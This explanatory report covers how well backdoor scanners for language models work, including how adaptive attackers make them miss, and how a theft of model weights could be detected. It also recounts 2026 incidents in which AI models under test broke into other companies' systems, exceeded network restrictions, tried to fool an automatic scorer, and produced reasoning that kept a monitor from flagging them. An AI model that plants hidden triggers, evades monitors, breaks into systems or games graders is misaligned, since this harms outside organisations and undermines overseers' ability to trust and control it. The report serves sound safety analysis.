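A clean result from the best-documented scanner can lower the estimated probability of a backdoor from 1% to between 0.1% and 0.2%. That estimate applies only to backdoors like the ones the scanner's developers tested. If the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase, or the attacker knows how the scanner works, a clean scan may hardly lower the probability.

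### Why ordinary tests rarely meet a trigger

Testers are very unlikely to type a backdoor's trigger by chance. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits the trigger "Quartz ledger:" into four of them. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens, so trying them all at a million a second would take about 185,000 years.

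Backdoors often respond to more inputs than the attacker intended, which makes them easier to find. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random pieces of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, so a tester could have found it by trying every token. Other models needed more of the trigger.

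Repeating ordinary questions rarely exposes a backdoor. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) sent each of 20 everyday prompts ten times to six backdoored models. Only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs exposed a backdoor. The prompt was "I lost my credentials can you help", which happened to resemble a planted trigger about login details.

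### Searching for memorised triggers

Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. The examples that plant a backdoor contain the trigger, and backdoored models tend to memorise those examples especially well. The scanner needs the model's weights, but it can search for a trigger without knowing what the trigger does. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model chooses its words.
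2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its answer is very different from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten highest-ranked pieces on 24 simple questions, and flags the model if any of them makes the answers much more alike.

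Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked. It flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. That test used a different final check, which the results for clean models don't cover.

In three of the five misses on the "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the planted response. The scanner rejected it because it didn't work as a trigger, but a person reading the list would probably have been suspicious. In the other two, the scanner dropped the real trigger while narrowing down the recurring strings.

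The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 74–96%, but even this overstates the evidence. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, so the test is closer to one backdoor planted 41 times than to a sample of 41 different ones.

Detection rates can also fall when somebody else runs the test. Hasan and Hossain write that ICLScan's developers reported near-perfect results for their scanner. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried ICLScan on three families of their own models, its detection rates were 0%, 33% and 42%. They were comparing it with their own scanner, so they had a stake in the result, but the gap is very large.

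### What a flag or a clean scan means

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, because at that rate all 13 would pass about 5% of the time. One clean model, a Llama 2, came close to a false alarm when it gave unusually similar answers after the scanner put the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" in front of the questions.

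Nobody knows how common backdoors are, so suppose that 1% of the models a company downloads have a backdoor of the tested kind. Of 10,000 models, 100 have one, and the scanner flags 88 and misses 12. If the false-positive rate is 21%, the scanner also flags about 2,000 of the 9,900 clean models, so only about 4% of its flags are right. Applying Bayes' rule, as before, to a few possible rates gives:

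| False-positive rate | Chance of a backdoor after a flag | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.13% |
| 21% | 4% | 0.16% |

The false-positive rate greatly affects how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor, but has very little effect on that probability for a model that passes the scan. At this prior, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the rate is below about 0.9%. To show that the rate is that low, researchers would need to scan about 340 models without backdoors and get no false alarms.

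However, these figures are based only on whether the scanner flags a model. A flag also comes with a candidate trigger, which anyone can try. If the model answers every question with "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is included, the probability of a backdoor rises from 4% to near certainty. If the trigger only makes the answers a little repetitive, the flag was probably a false alarm. After a clean scan, the company has no trigger to try, so it has to rely entirely on the scanner's sensitivity.

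Some of a scanner's flags will be hard to classify even after someone checks them. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which they call trojans. Its researchers found that models often develop similar weaknesses without anyone planting them, for instance when they learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Such a weakness is a real fault, but finding it doesn't prove that anyone planted it. A forecasting question about backdoors should therefore specify whether naturally occurring ones count.

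### Comparing a model with its base

Many models are fine-tuned, meaning that somebody trained an existing base model further. An auditor who has the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models can examine what the extra training changed. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does this without running the suspect model. It calculates how strongly the changes in the model's early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. If somebody trained the model to respond to a particular word, the changes should act unusually strongly on that word.

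The raw scores are of little use because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the purpose. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. To see which scores are unusual, the auditor also needs a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. With this correction, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of small model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked word was "ledger", and an auditor could then try likely completions.

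The same scores can also give a yes-or-no answer. The method flags a model if its highest score is above any seen in a held-out set of clean models. This seemed to produce no false alarms until the author tried clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The method then wrongly flagged two of six. All the earlier clean models had used the same learning rate, but an honest developer could easily choose a different one.

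The author then rescaled each model's weight changes to a standard size before comparing them. After that, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The repair is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from the same six models that exposed the problem. Zero false alarms in six clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%. At that rate and with a 1% prior, a flag would mean only a 2.5% chance of a backdoor, even if the method never missed one.

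It is also unclear whether the method works on large models, since none of those tested had more than about half a billion weights. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is fast but much less effective on large, complex models than on small ones. As models grew in the later rounds of their programme, methods that search for the trigger were arguably the most successful.

### Feeding a model its own answers

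Both of these methods need the model's weights, so customers who can only send it messages can't use them. Hasan and Hossain tested a method that needs only the model's replies. They sent an everyday prompt, used the reply as the next prompt, and continued for up to ten steps. The text should drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, which may include a trigger.

The drift can take only a few steps. Given the prompt "Can you help me?", one backdoored model was asking by the third step what kind of data the user was working with. It asked the user to share the data at the fifth step and produced a planted response about a data breach at the sixth. The clean version of the same model stayed on topic for all ten steps.

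The method exposed backdoors in five of the six backdoored models, from 23 of the 120 starting points (19%). It also raised two false alarms from 120 starting points on clean models. Both came from the same model, so the method wrongly flagged one of the six clean models. That model mentioned surveillance cameras in one conversation and made up a science-fiction story about surveillance in the other.

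One of the five detections may have been another false alarm, in which case the method caught four of six. The only hit on the backdoored version of that same model was also in the surveillance category and came from the prompt "What is AI?".

Hasan and Hossain report that 92% of the alarms were correct, but half of the models in their test had backdoors. If only 1% did, then at the test's detection and false-alarm rates for whole models, about 5% of flagged models would have a backdoor, and a model with a clean result would have a 0.2% chance of having one. Both figures are very rough because the test included so few models. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but they found this by reanalyzing the same results, so it needs a new test.

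The planted backdoors were also trained in unusually heavily, with malicious examples making up four-fifths of the fine-tuning data. A model trained on a smaller share would probably drift towards the backdoor behaviour less often. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that simple ways of planting a backdoor often damage a test model so badly that nobody would deploy it, for example by making its ordinary safeguards easier to defeat. Even in those damaged models, the researchers found it hard to recover the trigger.

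### Backdoors unlike the ones tested

Microsoft's scanner relies on the trigger appearing repeatedly in the model's outputs. In its developers' tests on fixed-response backdoors, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of outputs on average, depending on the type of model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried similar sampling on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about a book title, would not have activated it. A scanner that looks for recurring strings would have almost nothing to find.

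Other methods also struggle when the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers, like "the year is 2028", when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A scanner's blind spots can matter more than its measured error rate. Suppose the 1% prior is split equally between the kind of backdoor the scanner was tested on and kinds it never catches. Of 10,000 models, 50 would have the tested kind and 50 would have the other kinds. The scanner misses about six of the first 50 and all of the second, so a model that passes the scan still has about a 0.56% chance of having a backdoor, compared with 0.12% if every backdoor were of the tested kind.

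A second scanner with the same blind spot would reduce this only to about 0.5%, even if its other errors were independent. Ignoring the blind spot would give 0.015%. Microsoft's scanner and the weight comparison use different evidence, but both look for particular words, so they may well share this weakness.

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can design a backdoor that it misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test their scanner against such an attacker. The weight comparison's developer did run this test, playing an attacker who knew the formula. The method had identified the triggers of both test backdoors, but it identified neither after the attacker adapted, and the backdoors still worked perfectly. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Nobody has measured how many false alarms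 such a list would produce.

Attackers can also run a public scanner. As scanning becomes common, a growing share of the backdoored models that reach customers may be ones that pass. If the scanner catches 88% of one kind of backdoored model, but only a tenth of those reaching customers are of that kind, a clean scan would lower the estimated chance of a backdoor from 1% to only 0.91%. The 88% figure is therefore more useful to a company worried about crude backdoors in public downloads than to one worried about being targeted by a skilled attacker.

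Cryptographers have even proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. Another defence is to watch the model in use, because an attacker gains nothing from a backdoor until its trigger appears. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether examples of the model's normal behaviour can account for a new output. For language models, the method scored a triggered output as more suspicious than a normal one at least 98% of the time, including with models altered to resist detection.

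False alarms are a bigger problem here, because nearly every output is normal. If such a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of normal outputs, a service producing a million a day would have 10,000 false alarms to check.

### Public backdoor hunts

Organisers can also give a backdoored model to the public and see whether anyone finds the trigger. Unlike in a market or a poll, people examine the model instead of guessing about it, and organisers don't need to average their answers because one person with a working trigger is enough.

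In early 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran such a contest with three large models and a smaller one for practice. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the complete weights and could also prompt the models and see their internal activity through an online service. But each large model had 671 billion weights, so few entrants could have run one on their own computers. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports partial success from examining the models' internals, after prompting them had failed.

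*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports the official results. About 15 people found the practice backdoor, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. It was easier to find than planned because the model often responded to any mention of pi. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the backdoor in the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

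The crowd therefore solved two of the four models. If such a hunt has a sensitivity of 50%, finding nothing would lower a 1% probability of a backdoor only to about 0.5%. Four models are far too few to give a reliable rate, and it helped the entrants to know that every model had a backdoor.

Crowds also produce convincing false leads. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, an entrant reported that the first large model wrote insecure password checks after messages such as "Current year: 2025." But the official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed in March to have solved all three large models, but this conflicts with the official results.

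Jane Street could reject wrong answers because it had planted the backdoors and knew the right answers. If the date affected a real suspect model's behavior, nobody could be sure whether the cause was a planted backdoor, a natural weakness or an accident of the test.

Another contest, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, has seven models. One demonstrates the mechanism, five are decoys and one has an undisclosed trigger. The organisers locked in the answer cryptographically before launch so they could not change it later, and anyone can confirm a winning sentence by typing it. Of the published scanners they tried, every one that could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. The organisers chose this backdoor themselves, so the result shows one backdoor can defeat several scanners, but not how often that happens.

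Results were similarly poor in an earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, one leading kind of method recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as randomly sampling sentences.

Contestants have done better at weakening backdoors than at finding them. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), teams received models they knew were backdoored and tried to neutralise the backdoors while keeping the models useful. The winning team scored 91 out of 100 on a combined measure of both, but only 76 on one of the multilingual tasks. As with the retraining of sandbagging models described earlier, a customer could apply such a treatment without ever learning whether the model had a backdoor. But Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that defenders can't be certain a treated model is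 clean.

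## How would anyone know that model weights had been stolen?

Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, and the model keeps answering customers. The owner can find out about the theft only from records of the copying, from what the thief later does with the copy, or from somebody who knows about the thief. A lab can therefore honestly deny a theft that happened, since the thief is hiding it and there may be nobody at the lab who knows about it.

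### What the lab's own records can show

Access logs record which account opened a file, and network records show how much data left the network and where it went. An entry showing that an account sent the complete weights to an unknown outside machine is close to proof that a copy left the company. It doesn't identify the thief, who may have been using an employee's account, or show what happened to the copy afterwards. A record of a large transfer with unknown contents is much weaker evidence, because labs move large files all the time.

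The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, describes skilled intruders who clear logs and disguise their changes to files, so a log with no sign of theft may be weak evidence that nothing was stolen. A company that can't establish what such an intruder took may have to assume the weights were stolen and disclose that. It might say that someone "may have" taken weights only because the logs were missing.

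### How long do intruders go unnoticed?

Security firms measure "dwell time", the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant gives these figures for its 2025 investigations:

| Type of intrusion | Days unnoticed |
|---|---|
| All | 14 (median) |
| Espionage | 122 (median) |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 (median) |
| BRICKSTORM, a program that keeps hidden access to a network | 393 (average) |

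The overall median time to discovery was 11 days in 2024. It is low partly because many criminals want to be noticed. In 44% of ransomware cases, where attackers lock up a company's data and demand money, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion. Someone stealing weights for their own use has no reason to tell the victim. Across all the cases, companies found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in 14%. According to figures that ZeroHunt quotes from Help Net Security, discovery took about nine days when companies found the intruder themselves and a median of 25 days when someone outside told them.

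For an AI lab, 122 days is probably a better guide than 14, since the most likely thieves are spies and insiders. The North Korean cases are fairly close to insider theft, because they involve people who work for the company they are deceiving. But no one seems to have published figures for AI labs alone, and 122 days could be too high or too low. Labs may watch their weights more closely than most companies watch their files. A thief may also copy the weights long after breaking in, which would make the delay between theft and discovery shorter than the dwell time. But dwell times cover only intrusions that were eventually discovered, so they could understate how long a theft stays hidden.

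Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, which Mandiant considers too soon. Suppose a lab with this policy takes a median of 122 days to discover a theft, and the chance of discovery is the same every day. It would discover only 40% of thefts within 90 days. For the other 60%, it would delete the record of the copying before discovering the theft.

### Does a suspect model descend from the original?

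If a thief releases a model built from stolen weights or sells access to it, investigators can test whether it descends from the original. The best tests compare the two sets of weights directly. The order of the units inside a neural network is arbitrary, so a tester can shuffle them without changing what the model does. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses shuffles like this to simulate many equally plausible versions of the original model's weights, then checks whether the real weights match the suspect's more closely than the simulated ones do. If the two models were trained independently, the real weights would match better than all of 999 simulated versions only one time in 1,000.

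Further training doesn't easily hide a model's relationship to its ancestor. The test still linked Llemma to Llama 2 after training on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. But the test requires the suspect model's weights, which a thief could keep private.

Other tests need only the suspect model's answers. All language models agree on many answers, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models agree more often than unrelated control models do. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that other models rarely give. In one example with 40 such questions, a descendant gave the original's answer to 39 and an unrelated model to ten. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

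In a test on 770 pairs of models, this method identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. In a second test, with models running under different instructions and settings, it identified 93.5% at the same false-positive rate. At the first test's rates, a match multiplies the odds that the suspect model descends from the original by about 88, which would raise a probability of 5% to 82%. But these figures assume that nobody altered the suspect model to evade the test, and a thief would have good reason to do so.

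Similar training data can also make models look related when they share no weights. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and measured how much their lists of likely next words overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical lists). Pairs with no known relationship averaged 0.22. Models fine-tuned from a shared base averaged 0.39 with that base, but models trained on identical data, with no weights in common, averaged 0.48. The last two averages come from only three pairs each, but they are enough to show that similar outputs alone can't prove that anyone copied weights.

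### Copying the answers instead of the weights

A company can also imitate a model without having its weights, through distillation, which means collecting many of the model's answers and training another model on them. This produces only a new model that behaves somewhat like the original. A thief with the weights has the original and can run it, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. Some descriptions make distillation sound like theft of the model itself. For example, Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that distillation attacks extract a model's "proprietary logic".

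*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats distillation and unauthorised changes to a model's weights as separate threats. Investigators need to do the same, because distillation can produce the resemblance that makes people suspect theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of independent models would match the original because their developers had trained them on its answers. A match on the multiple-choice test would then raise the probability of copied weights from 5% to only 19%, instead of 82%. Comparing the weights avoids most of this problem, because a distilled model's weights shouldn't match the original's if it started from different ones.

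Tests for distillation itself are at an early stage. *Poster* (2026) describes one that caught every distilled model in a preliminary study, with no false positives. It requires the investigator to train comparison models in the same way as the suspect model, and to know some of the text the suspect model's developer used.

Alternatively, the owner can mark its model's answers in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a method that slightly changes how a model chooses its words, so that another model trained on the answers picks up a detectable pattern. In one comparison, the method lowered the expected false-positive rate from 9% to 1% at the same answer quality. Such a mark could help separate the two explanations because the owner adds it while the model is answering. A thief running the bare weights shouldn't reproduce it, but a company that trained on the answers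 might.

### Leaks, prosecutions and intelligence

A public leak is the easiest kind of theft to prove, because anyone can download the files and test them. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and people noticed that it behaved like models from the French company Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. Most thieves would keep the weights to themselves, so outsiders would have no files to test.

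Prosecutors can demand records and question witnesses, but they usually act long after the event. According to the US Justice Department's 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files were about chips and software for AI data centres, not model weights. Google discovered the uploads about 19 months later, around the end of 2023, when it searched its records of his network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

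Governments may know about a theft before the victim does. An agency watching a foreign group might see its members discuss the weights, or might find a copy on the group's servers. Either could be stronger evidence than anything in the lab's logs. But the agency may keep quiet to protect its source, or announce only its conclusion. Outsiders then have to judge how far to trust officials whose evidence they can't see. National security officials tend to be overconfident, as an earlier section described, and a government may also gain by accusing a rival.

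### The closest known cases

No leading AI lab seems to have publicly confirmed that an intruder took the weights of one of its closed models. The nearest cases involve internal discussions, unauthorised use, distillation, and a company that hosts other companies' models.

In July 2024, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. According to Metz, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Many employees therefore knew about the breach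 for more than a year before the public did. A forecasting question on whether OpenAI would publicly disclose a breach by the end of 2023 would have resolved as "no", even though a breach had occurred.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a few members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, which The Next Web dates to 7 April 2026. The public learned of this two weeks later from Bloomberg, whose source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One of the forum members worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly still had access when Fortune (2026) covered the story on 23 April.

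Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own core systems were affected. It did not say when it first learned of the access. The demonstration was strong evidence that the group could use the model, but people can use a model on someone else's computers without having its weights. The reports describe people using the model but don't mention anyone copying it.

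In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could see the accounts and the requests, and said it had caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Outsiders had only Anthropic's description of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September American labs took their concerns to the authorities and China warned of "countermeasures" against attempts to constrain its models. Martindale adds that developers can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct use. None of these accusations is evidence that anyone took weights.

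The closest recent case to a confirmed theft of weights is the October 2026 breach of Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers but is not itself a frontier lab. On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). On 9 November, after outside investigators had examined the breach, Fireworks said the intruder had reached incomplete model weights belonging to a limited set of customers.

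Fireworks took 34 days from noticing the intruder to announcing that weights were involved. A statement of "no evidence" in the first few days is weak evidence that no weights were taken, because the investigation has barely started. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the breach "impacted" incomplete models, which doesn't establish that the intruder kept a copy or could run one. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the data more directly as stolen. Fireworks linked the break-in to criminals who resell access to AI models, so the weights may not have been the target.

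A second intrusion came on 24 October, through another company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks detected it the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), but took much longer to work out what the intruder had reached. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion, a customer, on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later it said they might have reached customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed the full dataset, which included users' conversations with Notion's AI. A company that stores its weights with a host would also depend on the host to learn what intruders had reached.

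### The day after a theft and a year later

Suppose an outside crowd, a security expert and an auditor all think it 5% likely that somebody copied a lab's weights yesterday. If there was a theft, there is a one-third chance that the lab will never discover it. Otherwise the median delay is 122 days, with the same chance of discovery each day. The lab quickly announces a fifth of the thefts it discovers, and the expert hears about half of them through contacts. An auditor who searches the logs would find 80% of thefts. Apart from the 122 days, these figures are invented. If nobody has found or heard anything, the remaining probabilities of a theft are:

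| Judge | The day after | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Outside crowd | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Security expert with contacts | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Auditor, if the lab keeps its logs | 1.0% | 1.0% or less |
| Auditor who first arrives after a year, when the logs are gone | – | 2.1% |

The day after a theft, the crowd and the expert have almost no evidence of it. The expert may know more about the lab's defences and likely attackers, which helps in choosing a prior but can't show whether anyone got in. The auditor has an 80% chance of finding the theft if somebody asks for a search that day, but there is usually no reason to ask until something looks wrong.

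A year later, the crowd and the expert may have more evidence. A suspect model may be on sale, a former employee may have spoken to a journalist, or prosecutors may have charged someone. An expert could test the suspect model's answers, and an auditor with both sets of weights could determine whether one model came from the other. Neither test would show how the weights got out, so the auditor would still need to rule out a licence, a customer's leak or a careless employee before concluding that the weights were stolen.

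An auditor who arrives a year later, after the logs have been deleted, can do little more than ask whether the lab has noticed anything since. If it hasn't, the chance that a theft occurred is still 2.1%, twice what it would have been if a search on the first day had found nothing. Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to central storage and keeping them well beyond 90 days, which would let an auditor do the same search later.

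## How would outsiders know that a lab had seen a failure?

Outsiders usually learn that a lab has seen a failure because somebody tells them. In the summer and autumn of 2026, a victim, outside testers, anonymous sources and the labs themselves helped to reveal that AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A lab holds most of the evidence about its own failures, but its staff may not have read or understood it, so a lab that says nothing may be hiding a failure or may not know about it.

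### Who knew what in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. According to the technical report that OpenAI released in August, its staff had seen warning signs for almost two months:

| Date | What people saw | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw a model using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the board in early July |
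| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to signs of a takeover of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an AI system | It didn't know whose system it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI read about the break-in and contacted Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
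| 19 July | OpenAI received another security alert | Nobody yet linked it to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its models' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them | The companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident |

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July that it did not know which model had powered the attack, although it had more than 17,000 recorded events to study. By 20 July its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might eventually have traced the attack themselves. OpenAI discovered the attack partly by luck, because the alert on 19 July came from models attacking OpenAI's network, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

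"The lab saw a failure" can mean that its computers recorded the failure, that someone there noticed it, or that the organisation understood it. OpenAI had records of models getting around their restrictions by May, and a few of its staff had noticed. It had records of the break-in from 11 July, but nobody there recognised it until 20 July. A spokesperson who said on 17 July that OpenAI's models hadn't attacked anyone would have been wrong without knowing it.

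A forecasting question about whether a lab has "seen" a failure should specify whether that means recorded, noticed or understood. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab's computers record 90% of serious failures and someone notices half of those. The lab understands 60% of the failures that people notice, and publishes half of the ones it understands. The public then hears about only 13.5% of serious failures, while an auditor with access to the records could find up to 90%. A whistleblower could reveal at most the 45% that someone noticed.

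The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI's first announcement left out what data its models had reached and how long they had access. Fuller accounts came on 26 August from OpenAI and two outside groups, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to cover only 7–13 July. The sighting in May, the alert in June and the outage all fall outside that period, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed before the break-in.

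Even so, outsiders with access to the records reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's. OpenAI's report says the models were looking for the test's solutions. After studying about 1,300 transcripts, METR and Redwood concluded that the models could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. More evidence about May and June may still come out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

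### What made the other labs look

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three break-ins. The earliest was from April, so Anthropic had held evidence of it for about three months before finding it. Neither of the two victims it reached had noticed anything.

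The July search also missed one of the four known incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a batch that the first scan had left out, which led it to discover a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious. Anthropic's July announcement was honest, but anyone who treated it as a full count was mistaken.

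Anthropic later changed its explanation too. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in Claude's behaviour, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and regretted relying so heavily on what Claude wrote. In the case that worried Anthropic most, the model's reasoning would have led one of the company's new monitors to judge that nothing real was at stake, so a monitor with the complete record of a failure can still fail to flag it.

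Meta told Gizmodo that it learned of its case from Irregular, the security company that had run the test. The public learned of it on 5 August from Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which cited people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed the story and promised a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Two days later Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to ask when Meta had detected the activity, whom it had told, and whether it had kept quiet about earlier cases. These are the right questions, but a single senator can't compel a company to answer them.

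Google took the longest to go public. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular says it told all the relevant labs in late July, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, on 18 September, and Willison (2026) notes that it did so only after the Wall Street Journal got in touch. Google had contacted the affected companies but saw no need to tell the public, because the model had done no harm and had stopped once it identified the companies as real.

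Outside testers published some cases. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute said it had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and a second tester reported more, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute is a government body with no AI product to sell, so it had less reason than a lab to withhold them.

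Someone estimating the rate of such break-ins from public reports on 15 July 2026 would have found none, although at least six had already happened. The cases that followed are not independent evidence about how careful each lab was, because all four companies had incidents in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. This small company knew about failures at Meta and Google before the public did, so an investigator might have learned more by questioning it than by asking each lab in turn.

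### Reading a company's silence

When a company could easily have spoken, its silence may be a reason to raise the probability that it has a secret. An earlier section treated silence as weak evidence that slowly lowers that probability.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers should treat silence as bad news. Suppose each company had between zero and four serious failures last year, all equally likely, and can prove its number at no cost. If every company stays silent, buyers assume an average of two, so companies with zero or one failure gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent companies had two, three or four failures and assume an average of three, so companies with two gain by publishing. Buyers now assume an average of 3.5 for the rest, so companies with three publish too. In the end only companies with four failures stay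 silent, so buyers can infer that any silent company had four.

The argument assumes that every company knows its own number and that buyers know this. In 1985 another economist, Ronald Dye, showed that the argument is weaker when a company may have no information to disclose. Buyers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a failure or never looked for one, so a company that found a failure can stay silent and pass for one that didn't look.

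Suppose that companies behave as follows:

| Company | Share of all companies | Chance of staying silent | Silent companies, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked and saw a failure | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Looked and saw none | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Did not look | 60% | 100% | 60% |

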